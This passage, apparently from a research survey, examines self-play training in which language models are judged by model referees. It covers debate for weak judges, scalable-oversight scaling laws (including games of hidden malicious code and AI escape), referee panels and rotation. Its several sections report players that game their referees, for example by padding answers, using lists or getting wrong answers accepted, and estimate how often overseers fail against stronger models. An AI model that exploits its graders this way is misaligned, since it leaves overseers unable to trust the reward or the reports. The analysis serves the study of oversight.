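Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, used a similar game to teach reasoning. Their method, RARO, needs questions with expert answers but no program to check new answers. A single Qwen2.5 model plays both roles. As the player, it reasons and then answers. As the critic, it receives the expert's answer and the player's, reasons about them, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. In the mathematics experiments, the critic gets a reward of 1 for the right choice and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie is the better option when its chance of choosing correctly is below 55%. The player gets 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and 0.6 for a tie.

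Cai and colleagues tested this on Countdown (combining four numbers to make 24), DeepMath (a collection of general mathematics problems), and poetry. The poetry examples came from about 40,000 published poems. GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each poem and later judged which of two poems was better. The table gives accuracy for Countdown and DeepMath, and the win rate against the published poem for poetry.

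| Task and model size | Before training | Best alternative without a checker | RARO | Verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

On DeepMath, the learned critic produced about 60% of the gain that the verifiable reward did. But the expert answers there are just the correct final answers, so if the player reaches the same answer, the critic can't tell the two apart and its best choice is a tie. The expert answers therefore serve partly as an answer key. Two good poems on the same subject won't match like this, so the critic has to make a subjective judgment of their quality.

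Cai and colleagues also saw cycling when they removed the store of the player's past answers, from which the critic normally draws half its comparisons. Without the store, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath dropped from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the level of plain imitation. The critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, apparently because the player was reusing tricks that the critic had forgotten. Eventually the critic defaulted to ties, and learning stopped.

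Even with the store, both roles' rewards oscillated on poetry. Scores on held-out prompts also oscillated, but rose overall. Cai and colleagues leave open whether this was harmful instability or movement between equally valid styles. They chose each final model by its validation score, which came from the answer key or, for poetry, from GPT-5. A developer without a trusted measure couldn't choose the best point in an oscillating run this way.

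### Where the analogy breaks down

Every discriminator update in Goodfellow and colleagues' algorithm uses as many real examples as generated ones. Ye and colleagues have a teacher's answer for every prompt, and Cai and colleagues have an expert's answer. Much open-ended self-play has no comparable examples because it starts from tasks the model has just invented. Its examples of good work must come from elsewhere, often from the model's own higher-scoring texts.

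When other texts stand in for real data, the best discriminator outputs q/(q + p_g), where q is the distribution of those texts and p_g is the generator's distribution. The game ends when the generator matches q, whatever q contains. If 40% of the stand-in texts invent statistics, a perfect generator will do so 40% of the time, and the discriminator will give every essay 0.5. If q is also refreshed from the generator's own output, the game can settle on any distribution.

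A GAN's labels record only where a text came from, so a dull or dishonest human essay still counts as real. The discriminator may also recognise human essays by their typing errors, which teaches the generator to make them. Real examples keep players from drifting far from human writing, but someone has to choose examples worth imitating.

Discriminators also penalize players that improve on the training examples. A discriminator trained on human chess games would have given AlphaZero's strongest moves low scores because they were unlike anything people play. Likewise, a discriminator trained on a collection of essays would reduce the reward for an essay more careful than any in the collection. A developer who wants players to surpass their examples therefore needs a referee that measures something other than resemblance to them.

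## How weak can a referee be compared with the players?

A referee that measures quality instead of resemblance would let players surpass their examples, but it might then have to judge essays better than any it could write. Self-play with such a referee depends on the hope that judging takes less skill than producing. Discussions of that hope often confuse three abilities:

- producing a good answer
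- telling good answers from bad ones unaided
- telling good answers from bad ones after hearing arguments about them

A model might write dull essays on rent control and still recognise a lively one. It might also miss an invented statistic on its own, but reject the essay once a critic points out that the cited report doesn't contain it.

### Is judging easier than producing?

For some tasks, checking an answer is clearly easier than finding one. Multiplication confirms that 97 × 89 = 8,633, but finding those factors takes longer. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), a one-billion-parameter model learned to judge routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. It accurately told correct routes from incorrect ones, although it couldn't generate a single correct route. Its score for a route, like the score in SPIN, depended on how much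 training had raised the route's probability, so a route whose probability rises from one in a trillion to two in a trillion gets a positive score even though the model will almost never write it.

The evidence is mixed on whether models are better at checking facts than at producing them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that they are, but only within a certain range of exposure to those facts in training. It also cites a study that found no such advantage on factual questions, and another, on different tasks, in which models seemed better at producing answers than at judging them.

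In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Models that solved more problems were generally better judges, partly because judges often solved the problem themselves and compared the results. In 39% of the cases where a judge rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, its own solution contained a mistake.

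Stronger players' errors were also harder to catch. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Strong models tend to carry an early mistake consistently through to the end, whereas weak ones often contradict themselves. When the players were strong, filtering their answers with GPT-4o, a better referee, helped little more than filtering them with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

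These problems all had answer keys. In fiction, where there is no answer key, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance at predicting which of two machine-written stories readers would prefer, so a model that can write stories can't necessarily rank them.

### What a critic can add

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested how well a referee judges solutions with and without arguments, in the forum post *When does debate help a weak judge?* and the related paper *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The paper used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must infer how to transform a grid of coloured squares. A stronger model served as proposer and critic, and a weaker one as referee. The proposer wrote a solution, and the critic said whether it agreed and why. Both then argued for two rounds before the referee decided whether the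 solution was correct.

In one baseline, the referee saw only the solution, and in another, a form of consultancy, the proposer also defended it. Elasky and colleagues scored the verdicts with macro-F1. For accepted solutions, F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted solutions that are correct and the share of correct solutions that the referee accepts. Macro-F1 averages this with the same measure for rejected solutions. If 60% of solutions are correct, a referee that accepts everything has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of 0.375.

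The table shows all three abilities for each referee. The solve rates and macro-F1 scores are on different scales, so only the last three columns are directly comparable.

| Referee and stronger model | Tasks | Referee's own solve rate | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 12.5% | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 28.8% | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
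| Qwen3.5-35B, 122B | Code | 65.2% | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 120b | Code | 59.0% | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 52.0% | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Debate helped the referees in the first three rows, mainly by reducing the share of wrong solutions they accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those rows, the critic classified solutions better than the referee did alone, but in the other two rows the critic had almost no advantage and debate didn't help. The referee's solve rate doesn't explain the pattern, since Gemini 3 Flash solved the fewest tasks and judged best with a critic.

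The critic's advantage may not be the only cause. In the successful pairings, the referee almost always checked the solution itself before reaching a correct verdict, while in the other two it often just summarised the critic's argument. Those two pairings lacked both the critic's advantage and consistent checking by the referee, so five pairings aren't enough to tell which matters more. The larger Qwen pairing's gain over consultancy also depends on the prompt, falling from 14 to 7 points with a simpler one.

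Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rounds made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the referees were mostly adopting the critic's opinion. The Qwen3.5-35B referee's recall (the share of cases it correctly identified) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of that drop may occur because critics make mistakes on harder problems. The transcripts show frequent checking, but this doesn't rule out their suspicion, because the figures on checking cover only correct verdicts and so exclude every case where a wrong critic misled the referee.

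The forum post adds mathematics problems and counts two more successes. In one, gpt-oss-20b as referee scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. Debate looked helpful only because consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution unopposed, had made the referee worse.

### Is a critic that may agree an opponent?

A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that the setup wasn't adversarial debate and called it "a scaffolded grader". The critic can agree with the proposer, and neither is assigned a falsehood to defend. The commenter argued that research on overseeing stronger models should test the adversarial case, in which someone tries to mislead the referee.

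Elasky and colleagues accept that their debate isn't adversarial and say they want to train models on both adversarial and cooperative debate. For the cooperative version, they propose a game that isn't zero-sum. When the players disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, neither gains anything, and both lose if their answer is wrong. The last rule penalizes agreement on a false answer, but someone has to know that the answer is false. With an essay, only the referee's opinion could trigger the penalty.

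Despite this reply, the main objection still applies to self-play. A referee that adopts a helpful critic's opinion may do well in these tests but badly against a critic that gains by misleading it. The trained critics in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Wells and colleagues did gain this way.

The commenter also worried that macro-F1 favours debate because consultancy makes referees accept more. If half the solutions are correct, a referee that guesses at random scores 0.50 when it accepts half of them and about 0.40 when it accepts 90%, although it knows nothing in either case. Elasky and colleagues therefore recalculated the results with Youden's J:

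J = share of correct solutions accepted − share of wrong solutions accepted.

On this measure, a referee that guesses scores zero no matter how often it accepts solutions. The advantage over consultancy remained statistically significant in all five successful pairings, so a change in how readily the referees accepted solutions can't explain it. Elasky and colleagues don't know whether the benefit extends to tasks without a checkable answer.

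### Turning the gap into a probability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the gap between an overseer and its opponent with Elo ratings, the system chess uses to predict results. They call the overseer the Guard and the opponent the Houdini. If their ratings in a particular game are E_G and E_H, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

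If the Guard and the Houdini have equal ratings, each has a 50% chance of winning. If the Houdini leads by 200 points, the Guard's chance is 1/(1 + 10^(200/400)), or about 24%. If the Houdini leads by 400 points, the Guard's chance is 1/11, or about 9%.

A model rated 200 points higher in general may not be 200 points stronger in a given game. Engels and colleagues compared general ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, with ratings in four games. In their theory, as a model's general rating increases, its rating in a game stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, then levels off. The slope of the rise shows how much general ability helps in that game.

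General ability helped in some roles much more than in others. In debates judged by a model, more capable judges were more accurate, but more capable debaters didn't mislead the judge more often, presumably because they also argued the correct side better. In a game about hiding malicious behaviour in programs, general ability helped the Houdini, which hides the behaviour, more than the Guard, which tries to detect it. Stronger Houdinis produced more programs whose hidden behaviour worked, but those programs were no harder to detect, so stronger models' deceptions aren't always subtler.

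This example applies the formula to an invented self-play run in which the frozen referee starts 100 points ahead in the game and the player's general rating rises by 100 points per round.

| Round | Referee wins if the player's slope is 1 | Referee wins if the slope is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | 50% | 64% |
| 3 | 36% | 64% |
| 4 | 24% | 64% |
| 5 | 15% | 64% |

Engels and colleagues also studied chains of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. With the best number of steps, they estimated that the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 general points stronger than the first overseer was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for hidden code, and 9.4% in a role-played escape by an AI. In most cases the chance fell further as the gap grew.

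The debate figure is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge that guesses wins half the time. The tested models also spanned only 274 points, so a gap of 400 lies outside the measured range, and each set of debates used just 20 questions. Those questions had known answers, so the same method could not score a Guard's judgment of whether an essay's argument about fairness deserved to win.

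### How many human labels a weaker referee can save

A developer could let the weaker referee do most of the judging and have people correct it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much human labelling this can save in measuring how good a model is.

Suppose a referee accepts 80% of 10,000 essays. People read 100 of them and accept 60, while the referee accepts 75 of the same 100. The referee's acceptance rate seems to be 15 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 65%. The 10,000 verdicts take little effort to collect, but the correction is only as reliable as the sample of 100.

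Let b be the share of the model's outputs that are good by human standards, and AG the share of outputs on which the referee and the human label agree. Dorner and colleagues assume that each output is simply good or bad, that people label a random sample, and that

0.5 ≤ AG ≤ b.

If judging is about as hard as doing the task, and the referee is weaker than the model it judges, the squared correlation ρ² between its verdicts and human labels is provably at most one half. The verdicts can then make each human label worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, which is never more than two. With 1,000 human labels, even unlimited verdicts can't give a better unbiased estimate than 2,000 human labels would.

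The actual saving can be much smaller. Suppose 80% of a player's essays are good, and the referee accepts 80% of the good ones and 45% of the bad ones. The referee then agrees with people 75% of the time, but ρ² is only about 0.10, so 1,000 labels with the referee are worth about 1,110 without it.

Uncorrected verdicts can even rank a better model below a worse one. Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 70 and 10 more right, and model B gets those 70 and 20 more right. Scored against the judge's answers, A gets 90 and B gets 80, because a model loses a mark whenever it is right and the judge is wrong.

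The possible gain stayed below two in tests on multiple-choice questions and on MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot answers, unless the judge was much stronger than the model it judged. Scores that expressed the judge's uncertainty helped somewhat, but the possible gain still stayed below two for the strongest models.

MT-Bench is closer to essay writing than most evidence in this field, but the theorem fits pairwise contests poorly. In a pairwise contest, b is a win rate, and a player wins half its games against itself, so the assumption would hold only for a referee that agrees with people half the time. The theorem fits better when people decide whether each essay is acceptable. Dorner and colleagues also note that larger savings are possible where judging is much easier than doing, or where data to train a specialised judge is plentiful.

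### Why the gap widens over the rounds

Dorner, Engels, Elasky and Zhou, with their colleagues, all measured fixed gaps between finished models, and none of them trained a player against the referee. In self-play with a frozen referee, the player keeps changing, so a referee that is adequate in round one may be too weak by round five.

A referee can become less reliable as the player improves at the task. Figures from Zhou and colleagues suggest that if a player progressed from the level of Llama-3.1-8B to that of Qwen3-32B, the false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B as a mathematics referee would rise from 32% to 83%. If the referee accepted 95% of correct answers throughout, Youden's J (the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones) would fall from 0.63 to 0.12. The gap in average reward between right and wrong answers would therefore shrink by about four fifths. GRPO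 would rescale the rewards, but it couldn't restore the lost information about which answers were right.

Players can also outclass a referee by learning what it accepts, without improving at the task. In Wang's experiments, the accuracy of answers sampled during training rose in 11 of 12 pairings, which could easily be mistaken for progress. But when the players gave their most probable answers to new problems, Wang detected no gain. In the two pairings examined closely, training had made the players choose their most probable answers more often but had not made those answers measurably better. Accuracy stayed flat with a 7-billion-parameter referee, but the smaller player's accuracy fell to 2% with one of the weakest referees.

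Whether a referee reasons before scoring also matters. Liu and colleagues trained players on open-ended tasks and had gpt-oss-120b score the results. Those scores kept rising when the players trained with judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters that reasoned before scoring, but not with judges that didn't reason. The scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which Liu and colleagues think happened because the players had discovered strategies for earning high rewards. But a strategy that earns high scores from both a small judge and the larger model it imitates doesn't necessarily produce better writing.

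In other training experiments, Kenton and colleagues' weakened referee became unreliable sooner than the normal one, and the frozen referee in *J-Zero* kept up with the players for only three rounds. None of these experiments establishes a safe gap between referee and player, because that gap depends on the task and on how hard the player has trained against that referee.

A referee's accuracy on round-one essays is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in round five. *VeriFine* (2026), which reasons about physical environments, addresses this by testing and refining its judge on the newest player's outputs when progress stalls or when the judge's rewards rise without a matching improvement on a fixed set of tasks. A separate judge, built from high-quality human annotations, measures that improvement. Doing the same for essays would require people to keep judging new ones, because annotations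 of early essays may not cover the faults that players learn later.

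## Do panels and rotating referees help?

When people can't keep judging new essays, a developer can add more model referees instead. A panel combines several verdicts, and a rotation uses a different referee each round. Both rely on the referees making different mistakes, so that a trick that works on one fails on another.

### Ways to combine verdicts

Suppose three referees score four essays on rent control from 0 to 10. The table shows four ways of combining their scores.

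| Essay | Scores | Average | Median | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and competent | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fools one referee | 10, 5, 5 | 6.7 | 5 | 5 | 3.9 |
| Fools two referees | 9, 9, 3 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Fools all three | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Averaging the referees' scores partly cancels random errors, but one very generous referee can still raise the result. The median ignores the errors of a minority, as does a majority vote when referees only accept or reject. Taking the lowest score protects against exploitation as long as the exploit fails on at least one referee. A unanimous vote works the same way, and *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) uses one to approve database queries when safety is the priority. Subtracting the variance from the average lowers the score when referees disagree, on the assumption that at least one is wrong.

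Strict rules can penalize good essays. A bold essay that two referees rightly admire and the third misunderstands also gets 9, 9 and 3, so both strict rules rank it below the merely competent one. No rule that uses only the scores can distinguish the bold essay from the one that fooled two referees.

Taking the lowest or median score also requires a common scale, which Bradley–Terry reward models lack. If one referee's scores for a prompt are all ten points below the others', the lowest score is always that referee's, and the panel in effect has one member. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues prevented this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) by adding a training term that pulls the two scores in each preference pair towards a sum of zero. Majority votes between pairs of essays need no scale, but they can form cycles, as they do for the three raters in the first section.

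### Early results

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found in *Replacing Judges with Juries* that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost. The panel also showed less bias towards models related to the judges. But it was used for evaluation, not to set a reward, so no player was learning to fool it.

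Models on a panel may agree because they share the same errors, so their agreement is not reassuring by itself. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) averaged the scores of three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and checked them against panels of experts, with generally good agreement. Using the median offered no clear advantage, because the three models agreed so closely with one another.

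Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested panels under optimisation. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model served as the gold standard. The five referees trained on the same preference data and differed only in random seeds. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, best-of-n sampling with the average score still over-optimised. With the lowest score or the variance penalty, the gold score didn't fall, even when the referees chose from 12,500 answers. In reinforcement learning, those two rules needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. A single referee needed a penalty 20 times as large, which substantially reduced performance.

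Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five models that differed only in random seed, then turned each into five reward models per task. All 25 referees for a task were about equally accurate on ordinary examples, but they disagreed more about texts from a player that had trained against one of them. When five separately pretrained referees chose the best of many summaries, their choices beat the untrained player's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five referees that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single referee. A larger reward model judged these comparisons. Averaging the referees' scores usually worked about as well as any other way of combining them, perhaps because nobody had deliberately corrupted the labels.

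Some exploits worked on every member of the panel. After training against the panel, the assistant used a list format in about half its answers, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. When the referees checked only for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a panel's members disagree usefully about borderline texts but can all make the same mistake on texts far from their training data. Self-play can keep moving players towards such texts.

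### How many votes is a panel worth?

Suppose the errors of n referees all have variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ² [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

For m independent referees it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the panel's effective number of votes:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Five referees with a correlation of 0.3 count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.3) = 5/2.2, or about 2.3 independent votes. Ten count as 2.7 and a hundred as 3.26. However many referees there are, the total stays below 1/0.3, or about 3.33.

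*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The first three tasks in the table have 100 human labels per item, and the majority label counts as correct.

| Task | Average correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
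| The same, with other sentences (SNLI) | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which explanation is more likely? (AlphaNLI) | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Which chatbot answer is better? (RewardBench) | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Choosing models from different companies helped little. On the first task, the average correlation was 0.39 between families and about 0.44 within them, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason first raised the average correlation to 0.46. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. More elaborate vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. People were more independent than the models, with ten human labels worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent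 votes.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern among 15 models. On questions they got wrong, the models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. However, finding the best model requires an answer key, which a developer working on essays doesn't have, so a panel may still be a sensible precaution against choosing a bad referee.

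Better models don't necessarily make a more independent panel. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. Random errors would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

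Kim and colleagues' third test is closer to judging essays, because it has no single correct answer. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared a sample of these ratings with human ones. For two typical models from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. At that level, five referees would be worth only 1.4 independent votes. This may overstate the problem, because any error in a human rating affects both models' differences in the same way.

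When readers disagree, a panel could aim to reproduce their range of opinion instead of choosing one winner. Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested this in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, using the same three collections of human labels as Kohli. Their 32 models matched the distribution of human labels about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. In panels of five or seven, replacing up to two of the strongest members with weaker but less similar ones increased diversity, but raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Finding those replacements required human labels.

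### A panel under self-play

These correlations come from fixed sets of items, but self-play can search for texts on which the referees make the same mistake. Zhou tested this on the wrong arithmetic answers from the self-play experiment described earlier, in which Qwen3-4B trained on its own verdicts. The table gives the share of these answers that each referee accepted in one run. The last row is the product of the three individual rates.

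| Referee | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| All three must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |
| The same, if errors were independent | 23.9% | 47.2% |

This was the most conservative of three runs, and the panel's average after self-play was 65%. Even before self-play, requiring unanimity barely improved on using Llama alone. After self-play, the panel in the run shown accepted about 64% of correct answers and 55% of wrong ones, so its approval was weak evidence that an answer was correct.

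The player in that experiment had never trained against Llama or Gemma. When Zhou used the unanimous verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy didn't change. A fourth referee, Qwen3-14B, wasn't used in training, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.56 to 0.85. When the player trained on its own verdicts alone, that rate rose from 0.57 to 0.77. The larger rise with the panel suggests that training against a panel can teach players errors that more referees accept. But the two results come from different sets of questions. The fourth referee also belongs to the same family as the player and one panel member, so a referee from an unrelated family would have been a better test.

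Panels did better in Zhou's programming test, where no player had trained against any referee. The strictest of three referees accepted 26% of wrong programs, and requiring all three to agree lowered this to 16%. That is a useful reduction, although 16% is still 2.4 times the rate expected if the referees' errors were independent.

### Can any voting rule escape a shared weakness?

Zhou argues that no rule that only adds up approvals can. Let s be how plausible a wrong answer looks, and q_i(s) the probability that referee i accepts it. Zhou assumes that this probability never falls as s rises, and that the referees' remaining errors are independent once s is known. If the panel always accepts an answer that every referee accepts, then

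P(panel accepts | s) ≥ q_1(s) × q_2(s) × … × q_n(s).

Suppose each of three referees independently accepts a somewhat plausible wrong answer half the time. A panel that requires a unanimous vote accepts it 12.5% of the time. If training makes the answer so plausible that each referee accepts it 95% of the time, that panel accepts it 86% of the time, and a panel that requires only a majority accepts it 99% of the time.

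Penalising disagreement doesn't avoid this, because when every referee approves there is no disagreement to penalise. Zhou's full result covers only rules where an extra approval never counts against an answer, but the inequality above holds whenever unanimous approval is enough to accept an answer.

A panel can also be weak before any training if its referees rely on the same signal. Suppose half of all wrong answers look implausible and each of three referees accepts 10% of them, while the other half look plausible and each referee accepts 90%. Each referee then accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. If their votes were independent, all three would accept a wrong answer 12.5% of the time. Because all three respond to plausibility, the rate is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/2, or 36.5%, even if their votes are independent within each half.

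Real referees probably respond to more than one signal. In Li and colleagues' study of 32 judges, only 34 to 44% of the variation in errors remained after averaging, so much of it wasn't shared by the whole panel. Lukassen and colleagues found that judges can even have opposite biases about padding, so a player facing both kinds can't raise its score with every judge by writing more.

But Zhou's conclusion holds even without a single signal, provided that every referee accepts some of the same bad texts and training can find them. Referees that reject different flaws make such texts rarer, which should delay exploitation. For example, if three referees each independently accept 60% of essays with an invented study, a unanimous vote accepts 22%. By Lyu and colleagues' exposure formula, the player then receives about a third as many undeserved rewards, which may be too few for it to learn the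 trick. To rule out exploitation, the panel would have to reject every bad text the player can reach. For invented studies, that probably requires a referee that looks up the citation rather than another that judges how convincing it sounds.

### What rotation rewards

Suppose each training step uses one of k referees, choosing referee j with probability p_j. If r_j is that referee's score, the expected policy-gradient update is

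Σ_j p_j ∇E[r_j(x, y)] = ∇E[Σ_j p_j r_j(x, y)].

The right side is the update for a single referee whose score is the weighted average of all k, so over many small steps the player optimises roughly that average. GRPO's rescaling changes the weighting slightly, because a referee with widely spread scores gets no extra influence.

If one referee adds three points for an invented study and two others ignore it, the average gain is one point, and the player still learns to invent studies, only more slowly. Using the median or lowest of the three scores would give no reward for the invention. Rotation removes the incentive only if the other two referees together deduct at least three points. Its clearest advantage is that each essay needs one reading instead of three.

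The calculation also assumes that the player changes little between switches of referee. If each referee is used for many steps, the player may learn to exploit it, lose that ability under the next referee and relearn it later, much like the cycling in GANs.

Few direct tests of rotation exist, and none seems to compare it with a fixed panel of the same referees in self-play. *AgentTune* (2026), a system for training models that use tools, does something similar with prompts. It chooses the judge's prompt at random for each call so that a player can't fit one fixed prompt. But if two answers to the same task get different prompts, a difference in their scores may reflect the prompts instead of the answers. *AgentTune* can avoid this by having the judge score all the answers to a task in one prompt. Rotating referees can cause the same problem, so the same referee should score all the answers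 in a GRPO group.

The closest experiment rotates criteria instead of referees. In *Rubric Dropout*, gpt-4o-mini grades answers on a rubric, but each training step ignores a randomly chosen share of the criteria. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the results. On science questions, an 8-billion-parameter player's score fell 21.5 points from its peak when training used the full rubric, and 16.4 points when it ignored about half the criteria. On medical questions, the average score late in training was 28.2 with the full rubric and 30.1 with half the criteria ignored. Ignoring 60% gave slightly worse results than using the full rubric. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and these comparisons use only one run per setting.

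*Rubric Dropout* shows that ignoring criteria at random doesn't change the expected advantage, apart from a scale factor that GRPO removes. It only adds noise, with variance

f(1 − f) Σ_k w_k² δ_k²,

where w_k is the weight of criterion k and δ_k is how far the answer's mark on it differs from the group's average. Suppose one answer leads by four weighted points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of four criteria. Both have the same expected lead. With f = 0.5, the variance is 4 for the first and 1 for the second, so training gets a less steady signal from an answer that depends on one criterion. The paper offers this as an intuition for why dropout helps and doesn't claim to have established the mechanism.

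The same reasoning suggests that, under rotation, a trick that works on one referee would earn a noisier reward than a quality they all value. But rotation would do little about a bias several referees share. If two criteria reward the same thing and each is dropped independently half the time, both are absent only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together worked better in *Rubric Dropout*. A developer could likewise remove similar referees together, but Kohli's correlations show that company names are a poor guide to which referees are similar.

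### When unpredictability helps

Choosing referees at random can help if players would otherwise know which one to expect. If one referee always judges essays on housing and another always judges essays on health, players can learn a separate set of tricks for each subject. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) selects and weights judges separately for each item being evaluated. Players trained with such a system might learn to write essays that get sent to a lenient judge. Choosing the referee at random after the essay is finished would prevent this, but players would still learn any trick that raises their average score across referees.

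A held-out referee, one that never sets the reward, can reveal tricks that work only on the training referees. If its scores fall while the training scores rise, the developer has a reason to stop training. If both rise, the players may have improved or may have found a weakness that the referees share, as they did with Zhou's fourth referee. The held-out referee also becomes less independent if the developer repeatedly uses its scores to choose which version of a player to keep, because that selection favours players that exploit its errors.

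## How can real gains be told from gains only the referee sees?

A held-out referee is one of several ways to check whether players have really improved. Developers need such checks because the numbers from self-play are poor evidence of quality. The training score rises both when players write better essays and when they exploit the referee. A player's win rate against itself stays near 50% however much the player improves. If the referee changes during training, an essay that scores 7 in round nine may be no better than one that scored 5 in round one.

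Win rates also depend heavily on the opponent, especially in games with unequal sides. *SocialGym* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini, playing as the werewolves in the hidden-role game Werewolf, won 37% of games against itself but 89% against other models.

### Three players and three referees

Suppose a developer saves copies of the player and the referee after rounds 1, 5 and 9. Each saved player writes essays on the same prompts, and each saved referee scores every essay. These are invented average scores out of 10.

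| | Referee 1 | Referee 5 | Referee 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| Player 5 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| Player 9 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 7.5 |

The training log would contain only the diagonal (5.0, 6.2 and 7.5), which looks like a gain of 2.5 points. Reading across the first row shows referee drift, because the same essays score 2.0 points more under referee 9 than under referee 1. Reading down the last column shows the change in the player, which is only 0.5 points:

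7.5 − 5.0 = (7.0 − 5.0) + (7.5 − 7.0) = 2.0 + 0.5.

So a more lenient referee accounts for four fifths of the reported progress. Using the first column and the last row instead attributes 0.4 points to the player and 2.1 to the referee. The two calculations differ because the change in the referee affected some essays more than others.

A large difference between the gains measured by the newest and oldest referees would be a warning. If player 9 scored 8.5 under referee 9, its gain would be 1.5 points under that referee but still 0.4 under the oldest. The table can't show whether the newest referee has learned to recognise merits that the oldest missed or to reward a new trick.

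Scores within one column can also rise without better work. In Zhou's experiment, a frozen referee accepted more wrong answers after self-play, although accuracy hadn't changed. The table separates drift from changes in the player, but telling exploitation from real gains requires an independent check.

### Linking scores, as exams do

The full table requires every old referee to remain available, but a company may withdraw a commercial model. Exam boards have a similar problem. They can't retest last year's students, so they often repeat some questions from one year to the next. If the average mark rises from 60% to 70% but students do no better on the repeated questions, the new questions were probably easier.

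Essay exams add another problem, because markers can become stricter or more lenient. The many-facet Rasch model, which *Rating the Raters* (2026) traces to work by Linacre in 1989, separates the quality of a text from the severity of its marker. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to language models that rate summaries from 1 to 5:

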